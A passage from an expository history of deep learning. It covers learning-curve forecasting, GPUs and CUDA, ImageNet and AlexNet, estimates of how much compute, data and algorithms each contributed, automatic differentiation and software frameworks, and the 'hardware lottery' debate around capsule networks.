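In a 2012 lecture, Hinton rejected the popular explanation that backpropagation had failed because it could not make use of many layers. As in the Waterloo slides, he blamed slow computers and small datasets, but he gave smaller factors, saying that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. These factors depend on which later network is taken as the goal, so they do not measure a fixed shortage. He also explained that the poor starting values had mattered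 because the initial weights in deep networks were too small, so the error signal faded as it travelled back towards the early layers.

Karpathy's figures allow a rough estimate of how much modern methods and extra data each contributed to reading digits. Together they removed 58 errors. The methods account for 50 of these (86 per cent) if they are added before the data, and 30 (52 per cent) if they are added after. There is no single correct share, because the value of each depends on whether the other is already there, but on this small task ideas contributed at least half by either count. Karpathy's own summary is more even. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that algorithms, data, hardware and software all had to improve together, and that their contributions were "surprisingly equal".

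Digit reading already worked in 1989, but recognising photographs took much longer, and better ideas alone could not have done much to shorten the delay. At the workstation's speed, even the small 1989 network would have needed more than 400 days to make 23 passes over a million images. Photographs also have many more pixels than the 16 by 16 digit images and need a much larger network.

Missing ideas did cause some delay later. LeCun told Mitchell that in the years before 2012 he, Hinton and others were obsessed with training networks on unlabelled data first, one layer at a time, because they thought very deep networks could not learn otherwise. This proved unnecessary once they had ReLU, normalisation and a few other tricks. Most of the delay between 1989 and AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, therefore seems to have come from a lack of computing power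 and data, with missing ideas adding perhaps a few years. This division is uncertain because the two causes overlap. Researchers could hardly learn which tricks deep networks needed before they had the computing power and data to train them.

### What an observer could have measured in 1995

By 1995 researchers had a way to predict how a network would improve with more data. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, modelled the error on test examples and on training examples with a pair of formulas:

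test error = a + b / n^α

training error = a − b / n^α

Here n is the number of training examples, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and α describe how quickly the network approaches that error. Adding the two errors gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b / n^α, so a few quick runs on small training sets are enough to estimate all three constants.

Suppose a network trained on 5,000 examples misreads 1 per cent of its training digits and 5 per cent of the test digits. Half the sum of these errors is 3 per cent, which is a, and half the difference is 2 per cent. If half the difference shrinks to 1 per cent at 20,000 examples, α is 0.5, and 80,000 examples should bring the test error down to 3.5 per cent. More data can never take it below 3 per cent. As the error nears that level, the main limit becomes the network, which is too small or badly designed for the task,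 rather than the amount of data.

Cortes and colleagues used the method to decide whether to spend three weeks training an enlarged version of LeNet on 60,000 digits. They predicted from three smaller runs that the larger network would make less than half as many errors as the old one, and the result of the full training run agreed well with the prediction. LeCun's team relied on similar measurements during the 1990s. The team compared training and test errors at different data sizes, found that its networks were too small, and designed LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 in response.

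An observer could also have drawn such curves for neural networks and support vector machines side by side. That would have been more informative than comparing their scores at a single training-set size, because the curves of two methods can cross. Cortes and colleagues gave an example with three classifiers, in which the best one at 10,000 examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000. Jackel and Vapnik both co-wrote the paper, but two years later they bet on the progress of theory and on what people would be using, not on how error would fall with data.

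The limits of these learning curves were also partly visible at the time. In the mid-1990s, Müller, Finke and colleagues trained small networks on a CM-5 supercomputer for *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*. With very many examples, the error fell as 1/n, as theory predicted, but over a middle range it fell faster. Extrapolating from that middle range would have overestimated the benefit of more data. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, also describes cases in which more data doesn't improve performance.

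In 1995, an observer could have paid people to label a few thousand photographs and plotted the first points on a graph of a network's error against the number of training examples. This would have given a rough idea of how much data that network needed, but not of how low a much larger network's error could go, because each network has its own minimum error. Finding that out required training larger networks, and a computer that took days to train a network on digits was too slow.

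## Image recognition, graphics chips and ImageNet, 2006–2012

The computing power for larger networks came from chips designed for video games. These chips suit neural networks because training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. The layer's weights therefore form a table with one row per unit, and running the layer means multiplying this table by the list of inputs. When a program handles many images at once, their inputs form a second table, and the program multiplies the two tables together. Backpropagation needs two more multiplications of about the same size, one to work out how the weights should change and one to pass the error signal back to the previous layer.

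In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) timed a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units, which has 45 million weights. For a batch of 192 images, this layer produces about 2.1 million outputs, each the sum of 4,096 products, so one pass takes nearly 9 billion multiplications. No output depends on any other, so a graphics chip can calculate thousands of them at once.

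An ordinary processor, or CPU, is poorly suited to this. It has a few powerful cores and uses many of its transistors to store recently used data and manage the order of instructions, which helps with programs that must run step by step. A GPU uses more of its transistors for arithmetic. Raina and Ng's group used Nvidia's GTX 280, which had 240 simple cores and could read its own memory several times as fast as a CPU could read the computer's. By 2009 heat and power consumption were limiting the speed of single CPU cores, so manufacturers were adding more cores instead. Standard training programs could not easily use the extra cores, because each change to the weights depended on the one before.

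Copying data to and from a GPU could cancel out its speed. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5 per cent of that time was spent on calculation and the rest on copying numbers to the card and back. They therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and copied the images over in large batches.

### What CUDA changed

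Researchers had run neural networks on graphics chips before 2006, but they had to express the calculation as drawing operations. Such programs were hard to write and debug, and the gains in speed were modest. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let people program its chips in a language similar to C, which most scientific programmers already knew. The programmer writes a short program called a kernel, and the chip runs many copies of it at once on different pieces of the data.

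Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. He was not thinking about neural networks, which is part of why Hooker describes their success as a win in a hardware lottery. According to Understanding AI, investors disliked the expense of CUDA. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent by the end of 2008, although that was also the year of the financial crisis. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, so in 2011 the platform seemed to be failing, judged by its popularity.

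### Early tests of speed

Raina and colleagues worked on networks that learn from unlabelled data. Recently published examples had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights, and they wanted to train one with 100 million. This would have taken several weeks on a CPU, but it took about a day on the GTX 280 graphics card.

The GPU's speed advantage grew with the size of the network, because small matrices leave many of its cores idle. Compared with a dual-core CPU, the GPU trained a layer with about 600,000 weights 13 times as fast, one with 4 million weights 16 times as fast, and one with 45 million weights 73 times as fast. A researcher who tried a GPU on a network of the usual size would have seen a gain of about 16 times and might have underestimated what it could do for larger ones. The gain also depended on the network's design, since networks made of many small separate patches ran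 only about 10 times as fast.

These experiments measured only speed. Raina and Ng's group argued that larger networks might perform much better, but did not test whether their own networks recognised anything more accurately.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, the Swiss group of Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether accurate neural networks needed all the refinements researchers had added, or whether the old method had only lacked training time. They trained networks of up to 12 million weights with ordinary backpropagation, without using convolution or first training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data. Before each pass through the 60,000 MNIST digits, they slightly rotated, stretched and bent every image, so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

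The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 per cent. The previous records were 0.39 and 0.40 per cent, both from more complicated methods. A difference of four or five digits could easily be chance, so plain networks were not necessarily better. But backpropagation had trained a network with six layers of weights from scratch, which many researchers had doubted was possible.

Training that network took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. The card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as the computer's CPU, which would have needed about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". That was a fair conclusion for digits, but they had avoided a shortage of training data by distorting existing images to make new ones. This method can produce believable new 7s, but it can't turn a photograph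 of one breed of dog into a photograph of another, so recognizing photographs also required new data.

### Google's 16,000 cores

In 2012 researchers at Google trained a network with more than a billion weights on unlabelled images, using CPUs instead of graphics chips. Training took a few days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores, a cluster that hardly any university could afford.

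A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, took a couple of days to train a similar network, with 1.8 billion weights, on three machines with four GPUs each. They used 10 million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos, then looked for single units that responded to particular objects, and reproduced Google's main finding. The best unit for faces distinguished images with faces from those without 88 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for guessing.

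Copying the weights of even a modest neural network between machines over an ordinary office network would have taken at least eight seconds, while the GPU needed only milliseconds to process an image, so the group bought the fast connections used in supercomputers. Its first program ran at less than a third of the GPUs' rated speed. To speed it up, the researchers changed the neural network, grouping units into blocks that took input from the same part of the image so that the work became a series of ordinary matrix multiplications.

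They then trained a network six times as large, with 11 billion weights, on 16 machines. Its best units did worse than those of the smaller network:

| Object | Guessing | 1.8 billion weights | 11 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Substantial tuning of the larger network's settings and some changes to its internal functions improved these figures only slightly. Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms. A sixfold increase in size had produced no gain, as one would expect if something other than compute had become the limiting factor.

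### How Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet

The missing input may have been labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who moved to Princeton in January 2007, had already built Caltech 101, a collection of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied collections. She had also read the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and she set out to collect photographs of most of them.

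Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Removing verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns left about 22,000 things that can be photographed. Her team found candidate images with web search engines and needed people to check each one. Li first planned to hire Princeton students, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched a couple of years earlier that lets people anywhere do small tasks for pay. This let them finish in about two years and pay three people to look at every image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

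ImageNet had preconditions of its own. In 1998 nobody could have collected so many photographs cheaply, because the web had far fewer of them and Mechanical Turk, whose workers checked them, did not exist. The checking mattered as much as the number of images. Another collection, Tiny Images, already had 80 million pictures by 2008, but a program had labelled them from search results, and many labels were wrong. A forecaster who counted only images would have concluded that the necessary data existed before ImageNet.

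Few people in the field saw the need for ImageNet. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and others doubted that existing algorithms would benefit from so many images. When she published the collection in 2009, the conference put it in a poster session rather than giving it a talk.

### Two contests with small gains

To attract interest, Li's team started an annual contest in 2010 using a subset of ImageNet with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image. The main score, the top-5 error, was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Five guesses are fairer than one because many photographs show several objects.

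Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010, and the winner had an error rate of 28.2 per cent. Four entered in 2011, when the winning error rate was 25.8 per cent. The organisers had changed about a third of the categories in between, so even this small improvement is approximate. Both winners used support vector machines. Li wrote in her memoir that she had begun to wonder whether the critics were right and ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

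The winning systems worked in two stages. First, a program described small patches of each image using formulas that people had designed. A classifier then learned to match these descriptions to categories. Only the classifier learned from the labels, so a million images could not improve the descriptions. That probably explains why the extra data helped these systems so little. In 2012, after the data had been freely available for three years, the best entry of this kind had an error of 26.2 per cent, no better than the year before.

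### AlexNet

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by almost ten percentage points. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students in Toronto, built it with him. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the design, a convolutional network like LeCun's. AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. The first layer had 96 detectors, each covering 11 by 11 pixels of a colour image 224 pixels square. The last had 1,000 units, one for each category. The network had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5.

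The network was too large for the memory of one Nvidia GTX 580 graphics card, so Krizhevsky split it across two, which exchanged results only at certain layers. He wrote GPU code for convolution and made it public. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

Accounts of the contest usually give AlexNet's error as 15.3 per cent. That figure comes from averaging the answers of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole of ImageNet, about 15 million images. An average of five networks trained only on the contest's images had an error of 16.4 per cent, and a single such network had an error of 18.2 per cent. The single network's error is the best measure of the method, and it was still eight points lower than the runner-up's 26.2 per cent, which came from averaging several classifiers.

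#### What the newer ideas contributed

AlexNet differed from LeNet in more than size. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several of its features separately, mostly by training the network with and without them.

| Feature | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Small test network reached a set training error six times as fast |
| Twice as many detectors in most convolutional layers, on two cards instead of one | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
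| Scaling each unit's output according to its neighbours' | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Overlapping regions when summarising a map | Top-5 error 0.3 points lower |
| Averaging five networks | Top-5 error 1.8 points lower |
| Training first on 15 million images, with one extra layer | Top-5 error 1.6 points lower |

Krizhevsky's team considered ReLU the most important novelty in its network. A ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The older function flattened out for large inputs, where the error signal almost vanished and the weights hardly moved. ReLU therefore reduced the compute needed for training. The team wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. ReLU made no substantial difference in Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network, which fits the view that its value depended on network size.

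Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network memorised its training images too closely. The paper does not report how much higher the test error would have been. The team also trained on randomly chosen squares from each photograph and on their mirror images, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, though most were nearly identical. Without these variations, the team would have had to use a much smaller network. Both techniques made up for a shortage of data, even though the team had 1.2 million labelled photographs.

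The small design changes in the table, the scaling and the overlapping regions, account for only 1.5 of the eight points between the single network and the runner-up. Most of the lead came from training a large convolutional network on labelled images. But this was practical only with ReLU, and worked well only with some protection against memorising the training images, so the tests cannot cleanly separate the contributions of old and new ideas.

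Some of this testing was done on a much smaller dataset. In August 2008 Hinton had students at a summer school label a selection of the Tiny Images, which became CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, argue from interviews and citation data that CIFAR-10 was essential because researchers could try out designs on an ordinary computer before moving to ImageNet. One of the three is affiliated with the Canadian institute that funded the summer school and after which the dataset is named. Krizhevsky's paper supports at least part of their case, since the sixfold gain from ReLU was measured on CIFAR-10.

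### Training AlexNet without GPUs

Two cards running for five and a half days make eleven card-days. The speed ratio that Cireşan's group measured, 40 to 1, would turn this into 440 days on one CPU, or about 14 months. Other measurements give a wide range:

| Assumed speed of one card relative to a CPU | Time to train AlexNet on one CPU |
|---|---|
| 10 times (Raina and Ng's group, networks made of small patches) | 4 months |
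| 40 times (Cireşan's group, digits) | 14 months |
| 73 times (Raina and Ng's group, largest layer) | 2 years 2 months |
| 100 times (Raina and Ng's group, convolution) | 3 years |

These ratios come from cards and CPUs a few years older than those available in 2012, so none is exact. With the older units instead of ReLU, the 14 months might have become seven years.

A patient researcher could have waited 14 months for one CPU to complete a run, and Google could have spread the work over many machines. Finding the design was a bigger obstacle because it took many runs. Two graphics cards could complete about 65 full runs in a year. This illustrates Moravec's argument that researchers need fast computers to find the right program as well as to run it.

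Earlier computers were far too slow to train AlexNet. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) puts its training at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Moravec estimated that AI researchers' computers ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998, the year of LeNet-5. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, training AlexNet would have taken about 30 years on such a machine and about 15,000 years on a 1-MIPS workstation of the mid-1980s.

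### How much of the later progress came from compute

Error rates kept falling after AlexNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the winning top-5 error as 6.7 per cent in 2014, 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person's error rate is about 5 per cent.

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to divide the progress since AlexNet between compute, data and better algorithms. They collected published results for more than a hundred networks tested on ImageNet and fitted a formula to them:

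accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly with its first guess, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C increases with the logarithm of training compute and D with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both can also increase with the calendar year, which stands for better algorithms. Compute and data are complements because the two factors are multiplied, so accuracy can never be higher than the smaller factor.

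For a network with AlexNet's compute, data and date, the estimated compute factor is 0.71 and the estimated data factor is 0.86. Their product is 0.61, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy. According to the formula, unlimited compute with the same data and algorithms would have raised accuracy to 86 per cent, while unlimited data with the same compute would have raised it to 71 per cent. Compute therefore limited accuracy more than data did in 2012, although the margins of error are wide enough to reverse the order.

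How much credit each input gets depends on the order in which one adds them, as it did in Karpathy's rerun. Erdil and Besiroglu dealt with this by averaging over all possible orders, a method called the Shapley value. For Karpathy's experiment, that means averaging 50 and 30, which credits modern methods with 40 of the 58 errors, or 69 per cent. For pairs of well-known image networks, it gives these shares:

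| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | None |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI, the research organisation where they worked, summarises the results as roughly 45 per cent compute, 45 per cent algorithms and 10 per cent data. These are averages over very different cases. The share for algorithms ranges from 25 to 71 per cent and is highest in the first years after AlexNet. The share for data is zero between AlexNet and ResNet-50 because researchers chose the same 1.2 million images for both, so it does not measure how much a larger dataset would have helped.

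The central estimate is that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every nine months, but the 95 per cent interval runs from four to 25 months. The formula assumes a constant rate of improvement, and most of the networks in the sample come from later years. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI retrained 15 published networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which is within the interval.

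Even if the split were precise, the algorithms' share might depend on the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data made up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the measured gains in the efficiency of language models between 2017 and 2023. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale. If image networks are similar, some of the gains behind the 45 per cent for algorithms would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. Compute is also much easier to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, but gives a range of two to six times for the yearly improvement in the efficiency of algorithms.

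AlexNet's creators wrote that their experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They gave no dates or amounts, and their forecast was only partly right. Results improved quickly, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that almost two thirds of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 came from better algorithms, and none from bigger datasets.

### What was visible in 2009

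Raina and Ng's group presented their GPU measurements in June 2009, the same month that Li presented ImageNet. By that autumn ImageNet had 8.9 million images. A reader of both papers could have estimated how long training a large network on a million photographs would take. The GTX 280 needed 29 minutes to process a million examples in a network with 45 million weights, so 90 passes over 1.2 million images would take a little over two days. This estimate is too low by a factor of perhaps ten, because a convolutional network uses each of its detectors at many positions in an image. It would still have shown that training would take days or weeks on a card an individual could buy.

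The observer could not have known how accurate the network would be. The ImageNet contest had not begun, so there was no score to beat, and Hinton's group did not introduce ReLU in its modern form until 2010 or dropout until 2012. The imaginary forecaster of 2005 predicted a million labelled photographs by 2010 and a network that could name the main object in four out of five new ones. The photographs were available by 2010. In 2012, AlexNet's five guesses included the right answer for more than four in five images, but its first guess was right for only about three in five.

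Researchers who adopted the new hardware were also unsure how to use it. Raina and Ng's group wanted GPUs for learning from unlabelled images, and the Google and Coates projects continued in that direction. Even Krizhevsky's team expected unlabelled training to help and left it out only to keep the experiments simple. These researchers were right that the hardware mattered, but most of them expected it to benefit a different method from the one that won in 2012.

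Hinton was among the first to see what Nvidia's graphics cards could do. In 2009 his group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and the results surprised him. He told a conference audience of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then wrote to the company to say he had done so and ask for a free one. Nvidia refused. Li was hardly thinking about neural networks. In 2009 she took ImageNet with her to Stanford, where Ng's group had its GPU programs. The dataset and much of the necessary expertise were at the same university for three years, but the network that combined them came from Toronto.

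Other teams copied AlexNet within a year of its win. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams took part in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The winner, the company Clarifai, had an error of 11.7 per cent. Krizhevsky's public code and the published details of ReLU and dropout made copying much easier. But the GTX 580 had been on sale since late 2010 and the images had been free since the first contest, so most of these teams could have obtained the same hardware and data almost two years before AlexNet.

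## Software frameworks and automatic differentiation

Krizhevsky had to write AlexNet's GPU code himself. For a few more years, most researchers with a new kind of network also had to work out the derivatives needed for training and write code to calculate them quickly on a GPU.

A derivative measures how fast the error changes as one weight changes. Training needs a derivative for every weight, and together these make up the gradient. The survey *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers worked out the formulas by hand for each new model and then typed them in, which was slow and led to mistakes. An easier method was to change one weight at a time slightly and rerun the network to measure the effect on the error. With AlexNet's 60 million weights, that would have meant about 60 million runs for every update to the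 weights.

Writing fast code for a chip was a separate skill. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018) lists what a programmer must do just to multiply two matrices quickly on an Nvidia card. The programmer cuts the matrices into tiles that fit the chip's small, fast memory, tries different tile sizes, and chooses the order of the loops. One matrix may also need rearranging so that the chip can read neighbouring numbers together. An unusual operation or a different chip requires more tuning.

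A software framework is a library that calculates the derivatives of a model and runs prepared code for the chip. The researcher describes the model and doesn't have to do either job.

### Automatic differentiation on a small example

Frameworks compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which works because any calculation is a chain of simple steps with known derivatives. For example, a network with a single weight w multiplies its input x by w and should produce the target t. Its error is (w·x − t)². With x = 3, w = 2 and t = 5, the program calculates 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 − 5 = 1, then 1² = 1.

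| Step | Value | Forward: how fast this number changes with w | Backward: how fast the error changes with this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| a = w·x | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| b = a − t | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| error = b² | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The forward method works down the table. It starts with 1, the derivative of w with respect to itself. Multiplying by x makes this 3, and subtracting a constant leaves it unchanged. The derivative of b² is 2b, which is 2 here, so the last step gives 2 × 3 = 6.

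The backward method starts with 1 at the bottom and works up. The squaring step gives 2, the subtraction leaves it unchanged, and the multiplication by x gives 2 × 3 = 6. Both methods give 6, which means that raising w by 0.01 would raise the error by about 0.06, so training should lower w.

When there are many weights, the forward method is slower because it needs a separate pass for each one, while the backward method gets all the derivatives in one pass, including the derivative for x, which is 2 × 2 = 4. If x came from an earlier layer, that 4 would be the error signal passed back to that layer, so backpropagation is a special case of the backward method. According to Baydin and Pearlmutter's group, the backward method typically takes two to three times as long as running the original program, however many weights there are. It also needs more memory, because the program must keep the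 intermediate values until the backward pass uses them.

### An old method that few researchers used

Automatic differentiation also existed before it had many users. Baydin and colleagues trace the forward method to a 1964 paper by Wengert and the first published description of the backward method to Linnainmaa in 1970. Linnainmaa wanted to estimate how rounding errors build up in a calculation, according to *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019). In 1980 Speelpenning wrote the first program that applied the backward method automatically to ordinary code. Oceanographers and engineers later used such tools, often on Fortran programs.

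Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014) wrote in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that machine learning researchers still made "scant use of available tools" for automatic differentiation. The two fields had little contact, and machine learning researchers reinvented backpropagation several times. They probably also had little need for a general tool while most networks consisted of the same few kinds of layer, since the derivatives for each kind had to be worked out only once.

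Baydin and Pearlmutter argued that automatic differentiation would be very useful to machine learning. They based this forecast on the idea itself and gave no date, but they were right, and automatic differentiation became standard within a few years.

### From SN to PyTorch

Hooker writes that Lisp and Prolog, the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, were awkward for neural networks, so most neural network researchers used low-level languages such as C++. LeCun and Bottou's SN was an early exception. Baydin and colleagues name SN and its successor LUSH as the first production systems to combine efficient neural network simulation, a general programming language and automatic differentiation. Later tools each made a different part of the work easier.

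| Tool | Year | What it made cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| SN | 1988 | Building and training networks without deriving each gradient by hand |
| Torch | 2002 | Assembling learning programs from ready-made modules |
| Theano | 2010 | Turning a formula into derivatives and fast GPU code |
| Caffe | 2014 | Defining an image network in a text file and reusing networks that others had trained |
| TensorFlow | 2015 | Running one model on many machines and several kinds of chip |
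| PyTorch | 2017 | Changing and debugging a model as an ordinary Python program |

In Theano, Caffe and TensorFlow, the user first described the whole calculation in a mini-language, and the framework then ran it. This let the framework simplify the calculation in advance, but it made loops and conditions awkward to write and mistakes hard to find. PyTorch, like the slightly older Chainer, records each operation as the program runs and then works backwards through the record. Researchers can therefore use ordinary loops and conditions, and the network can do different things with different inputs.

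In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of fast code for the most common operations. Nair and Jiang report that by 2018 nearly all popular frameworks relied on it and on a similar Nvidia library for matrices.

A lack of software tools does not explain why neural networks took so long to recognise photographs. LeCun's group had automatic differentiation from 1988 and still could not do it, and Krizhevsky succeeded without a modern framework. Frameworks probably did more to spread the method afterwards, because they let people who could not have written Krizhevsky's GPU code train similar networks and try out changes.

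### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that tools also affect which ideas researchers pursue. In her terms, an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks won in this way because they suited GPUs. She thinks software had a similar effect on rule-based AI, which stayed popular for decades partly because Lisp and Prolog were good at handling logical rules.

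She worries most that current hardware will hold back new ideas. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million. The investment pays off only if the chip stays useful for more than three years, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. This is why current AI chips are extremely good at multiplying matrices. A method that depends on other operations will run slowly on them, which makes good results harder to get, and without good results no manufacturer has a reason to support it.

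Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. This is a serious problem for the argument, because supporters of any failed idea could blame the hardware. Testing the argument requires separate evidence about whether the idea was good.

### Capsule networks

Hooker's main recent example is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017. An ordinary unit in a neural network produces one number, but a capsule produces a vector of several numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle. Each capsule predicts the outputs of the capsules in the next layer. A procedure called routing then strengthens the connections where many predictions agree, repeating this a few times for each image.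 The aim was to recognise an object by how its parts fit together, even from a new angle.

The first capsule networks classified MNIST digits as well as the best existing systems, with fewer weights than comparable convolutional networks. Researchers then struggled to make capsule networks work on larger images.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) blamed the tools after having trouble with capsules in their own research. Capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks. The frameworks depended on a small set of chip programs, called kernels, that engineers had tuned by hand, and none of them fitted capsules.

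Barham and Isard also tested compilers that generate new kernels automatically, using an ordinary convolution for which they had well-tuned code to compare. In one case, the generated kernel was still eight times slower than the tuned code after an hour's search. Another search beat a hand-written version after about 17 minutes, but a full network may need many kernels. The fastest way to run capsules was to build them from operations the frameworks already had, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

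Nair and Jiang had already tried one of these compilers on a small capsule network for digits. The compiler and some improvements to the ordinary PyTorch code together made training 2.2 times as fast. But PyTorch could not differentiate the new kernels automatically, so they had to write the gradients themselves. The compiler also hung on one important operation and produced nothing for it.

### The case against capsules

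Other researchers found faults in capsule networks that faster kernels would not fix. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, compared five routing methods and found that they often did worse than setting the connection strengths equally or at random. Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2019), in *Limitation of Capsule Networks*, proved that two standard routing methods prevent a capsule network from distinguishing an input from its negative, and proposed a correction. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, found that simple convolutional networks could handle distorted images better than capsule networks, although handling such images was supposed to be the strength of capsules.

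*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough study and tested 121 designs on small images. The routing in the middle layers hardly changed from one image to the next, although capsules are meant to activate different combinations of parts for different images. Many capsules also stopped working during training because the error signal reaching them faded. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active on average.

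These faults appeared on small images, where slow code delays an experiment but doesn't prevent it. They are strong evidence that capsules, as people built them, were not a better idea held back by hardware. The results on ImageNet are harder to interpret. Mitterreiter and colleagues report that the best capsule network named the main object correctly in 60 per cent of photographs, about the same as AlexNet, while the best other networks reached about 90 per cent. But those networks came two or three years later and had received far more development.

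Slow tools may still have delayed the discovery of a better routing method, just as slow computers delayed Moravec's work on vision. Barham and Isard showed that experiments with capsules were slow, but they did not show that faster experiments would have produced a good capsule network.

### Moving code to a different chip

Even established operations can be hard to move between types of hardware. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured this for PyTorch and two Google frameworks, TensorFlow and the newer JAX. Hooker co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of her argument.

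Each framework has between about 1,000 and 2,900 functions. The team ranked each framework's functions by use, then chose the 20 most used and five at random from every tenth of the ranking. After removing duplicates and functions it could not test, the team had 63 to 65 per framework. It ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and on a TPU, and counted a function as a success only if it passed all of them.

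| Framework | Functions that passed on the GPU | Functions that passed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% |
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% |

Functions most often failed because nobody had written the necessary code for the chip. Popular functions did no better, with 46 per cent of PyTorch's top 20 failing on the TPU, compared with 44 per cent overall. Failure rates were almost the same on a newer Nvidia GPU, the A100.

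Functions that worked were often much slower. On the TPU, 81 per cent of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long as on the GPU. One function that sorts numbers took almost a second instead of 0.16 milliseconds, about 6,000 times as long. By contrast, 92 per cent of the JAX functions were faster on the TPU, for which Google had designed JAX.

The measured slowdowns are probably larger than real projects would see. Mince and colleagues note that delays such as preparing code for the chip take up a much larger share of their short tests than of a long training run. PyTorch's convolution function, on which image networks depend, was only about 1.5 times slower on the TPU. A researcher with a conventional image network could have moved it with a modest slowdown, while one whose method relied on sorting would have had serious difficulty. This fits Hooker's view that unusual ideas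 face greater obstacles, although the study did not measure whether anyone abandoned an idea as a result.

### Whether tools lead or follow

Most of the tools that made neural networks easy to use came after the networks had succeeded. Nvidia released cuDNN two years after AlexNet, and TensorFlow and PyTorch followed. Success attracts the people and money that produce good tools, so a correlation between good tools and successful methods does not by itself show that the tools caused the success.

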